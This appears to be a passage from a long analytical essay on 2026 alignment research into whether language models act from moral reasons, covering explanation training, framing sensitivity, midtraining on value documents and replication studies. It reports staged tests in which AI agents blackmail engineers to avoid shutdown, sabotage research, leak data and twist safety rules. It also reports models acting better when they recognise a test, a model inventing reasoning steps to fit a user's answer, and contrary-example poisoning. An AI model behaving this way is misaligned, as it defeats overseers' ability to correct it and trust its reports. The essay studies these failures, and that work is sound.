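Each loss falls as the description and the response agree more closely. When λ is 0, only the explanations change, to fit the model's behaviour. When λ is 1, only the behaviour changes, to fit the stated rules, and when λ is 0.5 both change.

Pres and colleagues first tested this on something they could measure exactly. They taught a model to write out flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of heads, and to state that chance for half of the coins. With the other half, the model, like Tom, could do something it couldn't describe. It produced flips in roughly the right proportions but couldn't say what the proportions were. For 40 of these coins, its statements matched its own flips less well than a single average figure for all of them would have (R² = −0.23, where 1 is a perfect match).

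They then trained the model's statements on these 40 coins, scoring each statement by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the model's flips. For example, suppose the model writes seven heads and three tails. If it says the chance of heads is 70%, its score is 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3, or about −6.1. If it says 50%, its score is 10 ln 0.5, or about −6.9, so training favours 70%. After training, R² for the 40 coins rose to 0.65. It was 0.64 for ten coins they had left out of this training, so the model had become better at describing its own behaviour in general.

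They next applied the method to rules about refusing requests. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the rules and wrote requests that the first model should refuse if it followed them. Before training, the first model refused only 36% of these. After training on explanations alone, it refused 92%, mainly because its rules described its behaviour more precisely.

Training on behaviour made the model safer. Attempts to get harmful answers out of it succeeded 15% of the time before training and 0.5% afterwards, although its refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. But its stated rules didn't become a better guide to what it would do. Gemini predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without access to the rules. After explanation training, the rules eliminated 81% of Gemini's errors. After behaviour training, they made Gemini's predictions worse,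 apparently because they were still vague. On the test with requests the model ought to refuse, a version rewarded for good responses without reference to any stated rule did slightly better than the version trained to keep to its rules.

A description can be accurate without governing what it describes. Marta's sister might predict everything Marta does without influencing her. Pres and colleagues count an explanation as good if it helps somebody predict the model's behavior, and they accept that "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would pass if it were true. After training, a model might correctly say that it refuses to insult ethnic groups while reacting only to a list of offensive words. One could check by asking it for an insult in polite language and for a history lesson that has to quote an offensive word. Pres and colleagues didn't test the model on requests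 of this kind.

### The same case in five wordings

If a model's conduct changes when all the relevant facts stay the same, its stated reasons can't fully explain what it does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, therefore argue that a model must be coherent before we can sensibly ask whether it has the right values. They set four conditions:

- The model's verdict doesn't depend on wording.
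- As the stakes rise, its verdicts move in one direction or stay put.
- It doesn't choose more or less at random.
- It takes an option that everyone affected prefers and everyone in authority permits.

The researchers tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent notices a chemical leak at a plant. It has instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that somebody must act at once. The researchers wrote each case in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every version 100 times. At the same level of seriousness, rewording a case changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, rewording made a difference of more than 50 points in at least one job.

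If a model stops the leak when it is described one way and waits when the same leak is described another way, no fact about the leak explains the difference. The model might give an excellent reason each time, but neither reason would explain why it acted one time and not the other.

The same experiment also gives evidence that models respond to relevant facts. In another job, the agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had said she couldn't afford one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96% of the time when it cost slightly more and 2% of the time when it would take half her monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, verdicts stayed the same or moved almost entirely in one direction as the stakes rose. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing alignment can apply to, which seems too strong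 for a model whose advice follows the price so closely. It is fairer to conclude that wording and relevant facts both influence the models, and that we can't tell from a single answer how much each contributed.

The condition about randomness is also open to dispute. The researchers designed the cases so that both actions were defensible, and a person who thinks either is acceptable may reasonably do one today and the other tomorrow. Coherence is also compatible with very bad values. Libert and colleagues accept this when they call it a floor and not a target. They scored only what the agents did. Asking for a reason after each run would have shown whether the reasons changed along with the verdicts.

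### Only rephrasing

Some people think such experiments are beside the point because a model can't act for moral reasons at all. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues this in "No, Artificial Intelligence is not Conscious" (title as given in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, 2026), an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 June 2026. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarises his opening argument. A model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, but nobody thinks it has brought them to life. If the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines, Chiang thinks the chatbot is still as fictional as Caesar.

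Chiang accepts that machines can play chess and perhaps write computer code without having experiences, even though people once expected otherwise. But he thinks moral reasoning is different in kind, because it depends on feelings shaped by a person's own history of making decisions, seeing how they affect others, and being affected by other people's decisions. He argues that a model has no such history, so it can only rephrase moral reasoning from its training text.

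One reply is that Marta probably learned her reason from other people too, and can still act on it. If a model correctly distinguishes new cases, such as the two about the infertile husband, its "rephrasing" must include applying reasons to combinations of facts that nobody had put together before. That the chatbot is a fictional character also matters less once it can act. Unlike a fictional Caesar, who can't invade Gaul, an agent that arranges deliveries can actually reveal a woman's address to her former husband.

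Chiang's point about consequences is harder to dismiss. A man who makes a cruel joke and sees his friend's face learns something he might not learn by reading about cruelty. Raters do correct a model, but they usually aren't the people its advice affects, and they may reward an answer that merely sounds kind. This is good reason to expect a model to misjudge some situations, but it doesn't prove that the model can't be guided by what it gets right.

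### Internal evidence

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) think an artificial system could in principle act for moral reasons, even without feelings, though they don't think current systems have all the abilities this requires. They start from John Rawls's idea that citizens must be able to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Because Rawls wanted to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take the difference to be reliability. On their view, a system acts from a principle if it would follow the principle even when breaking it would be to the system's advantage, and this doesn't require feelings. One could test this by putting the system on the winning side of a simulated vote, then on the losing side, and checking whether it applies the same principles.

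Arpaly's merchant is a problem for this view. He is honest only for the money, but he is perfectly reliable in a world where fair prices always pay. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that we should also test him in a world where cheating pays. That would expose the merchant, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

They also suggest that a monitor that blocks forbidden actions might play the role in an artificial system that a motive plays in a person. This is less plausible. If a bodyguard grabs a thief's wrist whenever the thief reaches for a purse, the thief never steals anything, but he isn't acting from a principle.

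Evidence from inside a model could help settle whether its stated reasons govern what it does. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a user asked for the result of a calculation that the model couldn't do and said that he had got 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, but the researchers could see from its internal activity that it had started from the user's answer and worked backwards to a step that would produce it.

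The same approach might work for a moral reason. Researchers could look for the internal activity that represents the owner's need for the wallet, suppress it, and ask the model what to do. If the model still recommended returning the wallet and still gave the owner's need as its reason, that would be evidence that it had reached the recommendation in some other way. If the recommendation changed, the need had probably contributed to the original one.

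Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that if we can tell when a system isn't acting for a reason, we should also be able to tell when it is. But the second is harder, because finding a state inside a model that represents a fact and causes its behavior wouldn't be enough. A thermostat has a state that represents the cold and causes it to switch on the heating. For Cullity, it must also seem to the agent that there is a reason to act, and nobody knows what to look for inside a model that would show this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that nobody can show it in a person either. They cite Kant, who held that we can never be certain of our own motives, and they think it's unfair to demand proof about machines that we couldn't give about ourselves.

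They also say that leading models judge cases more consistently than typical people when the framing changes. That claim is hard to reconcile with shifts of up to 99 points, although Libert and colleagues didn't test people for comparison.

### Whether a model can be answerable

A model might act for reasons without being answerable to anyone. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom's view that people who exchange reasons keep score of one another, tracking what each has committed to and is entitled to claim. Fenoglio argues that people score a model's outputs in this way, but the model keeps no score and makes no commitments.

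Suppose a landlord asks a model whether he may keep a tenant's deposit, and the model says he may because she broke a window. The tenant then produces a photograph showing the window was already broken when she moved in. The landlord has to return the money, and she will be slower to believe him next time. The model may write an apology, but it hasn't lost anything and doesn't owe her anything.

Fenoglio thinks more capable models won't change this, because answerability is a position in a practice, not an ability. People in that position can challenge one another and face the consequences when a claim fails. No behaviour could prove that a model holds this position, though he leaves open whether future institutions might give it one.

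A critic could point out that models often behave as if they were keeping score. They detect when a user contradicts himself, and in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues they withheld answers from a newcomer that broke their norm. Fenoglio would reply that behaviour isn't the criterion, but then his argument concerns a model's social standing and doesn't settle whether reasons guide what the model does. Agnes put Walter's blanket over a shivering woman because the woman was cold, even though Agnes has little standing in the exchange of reasons, since nobody expects her to defend what she did.

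Smith's account of answerability looks easier for a model to satisfy, since a model will defend almost anything on request. But if the tenant asks the model next week why it advised the landlord to keep her money, it may have no record of the conversation and could still compose reasons for the advice, much as the people in the Swedish park argued for answers they had never given. A stored record would show what it had said, but the model might still have to guess why.

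For now, the tenant should ask the landlord. Chiang and Fenoglio both insist that responsibility stays with the people who use a model, and the landlord can't meet that responsibility by telling her that a chatbot advised him. But he can give the model's reason as his own if he has checked it. If she had broken the window, that would be a reason to keep some of the deposit, whatever had led the model to mention it.

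## Training models on conduct and training them on reasons

A landlord who consults a model can check its reason before he acts on it. Before that, the model's developer has to decide whether to train it on reasons or only on examples of good conduct. In demonstration training, which uses only examples, the same examples can fit more than one rule, as they did when Ines learned to say thank you. Developers want generalization, meaning that the model behaves as intended in situations unlike those in training, but a model that has learned the wrong rule can apply it in those situations too.

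Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a 2026 attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. The team trained it on conversations in which the assistant did so. Each conversation was sensible by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Such results are hard to foresee by thinking about what a value means. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their support for 66 values. How similar the values' descriptions were hardly predicted the changes (a correlation of 0.05). Measures based on the models' internal activity, which nobody can get by reading a list of values, predicted them much better (up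 to 0.45).

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) explains why Anthropic gives reasons for most of the rules in Claude's constitution. The rationale is that knowing why a rule exists, unlike knowing only the rule, lets a model work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention. The paper also describes the opposite view, that a longer and more explicit list of rules would cover more cases, while values may be too vague to restrain a model in a strange situation. Two studies Anthropic published in May 2026 offer some evidence on which view is right.

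### The same refusals with more explanation

In staged tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to correct this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of staged dilemma, which gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

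The researchers first had Claude invent many similar dilemmas and respond to them, then threw out every response in which the assistant gave in. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining responses reduced misconduct only to 15%. This surprised the researchers, because every example showed the right conduct in a situation much like those in the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues then produced new sets of responses by adding instructions before each dilemma, for example telling the assistant to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still refused every temptation, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The results were similar when every set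 had the same number of examples.

Because the assistant refused in both sets, the longer and better explanations in the second set seem to have made the difference. The first set also gave reasons, but shorter ones. In one example from the first set, an assistant that assesses damaged ship propellers could sabotage a rival system but declines because this "would compromise my integrity". In one from the second, an assistant refuses to alter performance figures, points out that this would falsify records, and adds that the comparison is unfair and that it should object openly.

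Besides encouraging explanation, the most successful version of the extra instructions told the assistant to work within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. A model that learned this deference would be less likely to resist being shut down, whether or not it had also learned any reasons for it. To separate the effect of the deference from that of the explanations, the researchers could remove the explanations from the responses in the second set and train another copy of the model on what was left.

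Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the assistant gives openly, since they turned off its private reasoning in these sets. Those explanations may not have accurately described what produced the original refusals. They could still improve the conduct of a model trained on them, just as Marta might come to act on a reason she first made up to tell her friend.

### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

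A model that does well on a test after practising on near copies of it may have learned little beyond the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a set of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security specialist at an electricity company says that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network, and that attackers are exploiting the delay this causes. He asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks whether the company has fixed whatever caused an automatic response to cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated systems more authority.

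Training a model on three million tokens of advice about other people's moral problems reduced its own misconduct as much as training it on about 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

This is the study's best evidence that something general carries over from training, because the advice set never showed the assistant resisting a temptation of its own. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

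Claude wrote the advice set in several stages. It took a section of the constitution, invented a situation where it applied, and wrote and then improved the user's message. Next, it drafted a reply under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, using the relevant section, it rewrote the reply to fit the constitution as closely as possible.

Almost all the benefit came from the final rewriting. When the researchers left it out, misconduct after training was 19%, hardly better than the 22% before training. When they instead left out the step that improved the user's message, misconduct was 2%, about the same as with the full procedure.

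Kutasov and colleagues think the advice set works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The rewriting result fits this if the first drafts reasoned badly. But those drafts presumably gave reasons too, and they had almost no effect, so the presence of reasons alone can't explain the improvement. The rewriting stage asked for a reply closer to the constitution, which could mean better reasons, but also a fairer recommendation or more care about who should decide. When the assistant gives advice, its conduct consists largely of giving reasons, so researchers can't vary the reasons while holding the conduct fixed, as they can with a refusal.

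### Two explanations for liking cream cheese

Li and colleagues separated reasons from examples more cleanly. They first trained models on documents such as invented memos, blog posts and reports that discuss a set of intended values, and only then on examples of conduct. They call the first stage midtraining because it comes between a model's general training on text and its training in how to behave.

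In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. They first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

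The researchers then asked both copies about other subjects. The first tended to prefer the more affordable option in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had been trained on the same examples, so the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

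The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news article on the study, reports that the documents had to explain the preference as a consequence of the value. Mentioning both was not enough. This suggests that the model was using the explanation as an explanation, and hadn't merely learned that cream cheese and low prices go together.

The experiment also shows that a poor reason can be as effective as a good one. One copy formed political opinions from an explanation of why it liked a cheese. Similarly, if a mother tells her son not to hit a bigger boy because "he'll hit you back," he may follow that reasoning and hit a smaller one.

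Li worked on this in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, with the company's researchers advising, so it matters whether outsiders get the same result. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could with six models, although some of the original data and scoring code weren't available. They noticed that documents praising affordable things might make a model favour affordability all by themselves, without helping it to interpret the cheese examples. To isolate the second effect, they calculated:

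(documents and examples − examples only) − (documents only − neither)

Each term is how often the model expresses the value after that training. Suppose a model favours the affordable option 30% of the time with no special training, 50% after the documents, 32% after the cheese examples and 60% after both. The documents add 20 percentage points on their own and 28 when the model also sees the examples, so the result is the difference, 8 points. A result of zero would mean the documents hadn't changed what the model learned from the examples.

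Baines and colleagues studied six models and two values, which gave twelve results. Six were clearly above zero, one was marginal, and five couldn't be distinguished from zero. Their Llama model showed the largest effect for American values and none for affordability. They trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance. Explanations can evidently influence what a model learns from examples, but not reliably.

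### Bare rules, explained rules and longer rules

Li and colleagues also tested their method in a higher-stakes scenario. A model working as a company's e-mail agent discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a document of values for such situations that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

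They compared three versions of each of two Qwen models. The first had no special training. The second was trained on ordinary conversations in which the assistant reasoned about the values before answering. The third was trained on documents about the values and then on the same kind of conversations. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models. The table shows how often each version misbehaved.

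| Model and tester | No special training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents' large effect on the older model held up well. In the second test, they added little for the newer model. With enough training conversations, that model came close to zero misconduct even without them.

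Both training methods contained reasons, so this result doesn't show that reasons work better than imitation. In one method, the model trained on examples of an assistant reasoning its way to good conduct, and in the other it also trained on documents explaining why such conduct was good. Still, models trained on the documents and then on conversations *without* any written reasoning did better than models trained only on conversations with it. The better models can't have been copying a pattern of reasoning from those conversations.

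A further experiment by Li and colleagues tested the constitution's policy more directly. They wrote three documents around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values and motives behind each, and the third added many detailed rules to match the length of the explanations. They then gave models equal amounts of training based on each document.

Explanations and extra rules both reduced misconduct. The difference between them was clearer for policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In an example from The Decoder, a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule is supposed to prevent. Qwen2.5's rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

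Knowing what a rule is for should help most against this fault. Someone who knows that a ban on irreversible actions exists to protect people won't think it entitles them to harm a person. But extra rules also led to improvement, so explanation wasn't the only thing that helped. The experiment comes fairly close to comparing an understanding of why something is wrong with wider experience, a comparison missing from Plato's story of Er.

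The constitution's policy therefore has some support, mainly in cases where a model might twist a rule. But according to The Decoder, the same research found that specific guidance worked better than general principles, such as telling a model to behave like an ethical human. The evidence doesn't support replacing clear rules with vague explanations.

### Stories of admirable machines

People learn from heroes as well as arguments, and models may too. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about fictional AIs that behave as the constitution asks. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described only difficult conversations with users. Training on these stories reduced misconduct in the staged dilemmas. In one experiment, training on a large collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

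The stories weren't arguments, but they showed more than conduct, since the narrator often described what the AI was thinking and why it chose as it did. Kutasov and colleagues valued these descriptions, but they admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on about 340 million tokens of scenarios in which AIs chose well, another on the same amount in which AIs chose badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, with no safety training.

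On multiple-choice questions close to the scenarios, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved about as well as the copy that had read about good ones, and both did at least as well as the third. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject may have made good conduct more salient to the model, whichever choice the AI in the story made.

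That experiment used scenarios other researchers had written, not documents explaining a developer's own values, so it doesn't refute either of Anthropic's studies. The later training also differed. Anthropic followed its documents with training that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the benefit persisted. But the Anthropic experiment is worth repeating with stories in which the AI behaves badly. If those stories also reduced blackmail, researchers couldn't attribute the reduction to the hero's reasons.

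Some changes that had little to do with reasons or heroes also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools irrelevant to the user's request to ordinary safety conversations. Misconduct in the staged dilemmas then fell slightly faster during training. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved conduct well beyond the areas they had trained. Good conduct can evidently spread to new situations without separate training on why it is good.

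### Knowing the rules by heart

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about the constitution may memorise it without absorbing it. They found some evidence against this, since models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore be able to describe the values well without regarding them as its own.

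The Google DeepMind team's early models could list the traits that the documents described but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the finished experiments, documents were much better than example conversations at teaching a model to state the traits. Example conversations were more dependable for conduct, since they improved results on all four alignment tests, while documents improved results on most of them.

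Baines and colleagues produced a more extreme case in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, first read documents about clerks who follow a charter that gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. The researchers then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one. When the charter and profit favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

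They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, 2% of the set, changed so that the clerk chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter just 13% of the time. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. Another model, trained with rewards, sometimes quoted phrases from the charter while reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

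This result counts against judging a model by its principles, but it is weaker evidence about reasons. The documents mostly describe the charter's rules and present the clerk's purpose as following them exactly. They gave the model a motive for obeying, like that of the woman who returns a wallet because finders must return things, but little explanation of why the rules are good. A fairer test would add that explanation, perhaps that crews with few voyages are short of wages, and check whether 164 contrary examples still had the same effect.

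The same researchers returned to the e-mail agent and found that the documents explaining the values gave some protection against contrary examples. With 2% contrary examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it hadn't. With 20%, even the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as a model with no special training.

### What training can tell us about competence

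These experiments give moderate support to the developmental claim that reasons help to build competence, at least when the explanations are good and consistent with the examples. But much of that support concerns a model that reads reasons, while the original claim was about practice in giving them. The advice set comes closer to such practice, because training made the model more likely to produce its own explanations.

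These results do not establish that stating reasons is part of moral competence. The researchers counted how often models blackmailed, sabotaged or leaked, and a model could have scored perfectly without explaining anything. Someone who thinks reasons are useful only for acquiring competence would expect the same fall in misconduct as someone who thinks they are part of it.

An experiment could at least show whether the improvement depends on continuing to give reasons. Researchers could make the model trained on advice choose an action immediately in the staged dilemmas, without explaining itself before or after. If it still hardly ever blackmailed anyone, it would be like the grown man in the father's example, who has forgotten how to talk about other people's feelings but still notices them. If it went back to blackmail, then unlike most people who return wallets, it would have needed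 to write out its reasons to act on them.
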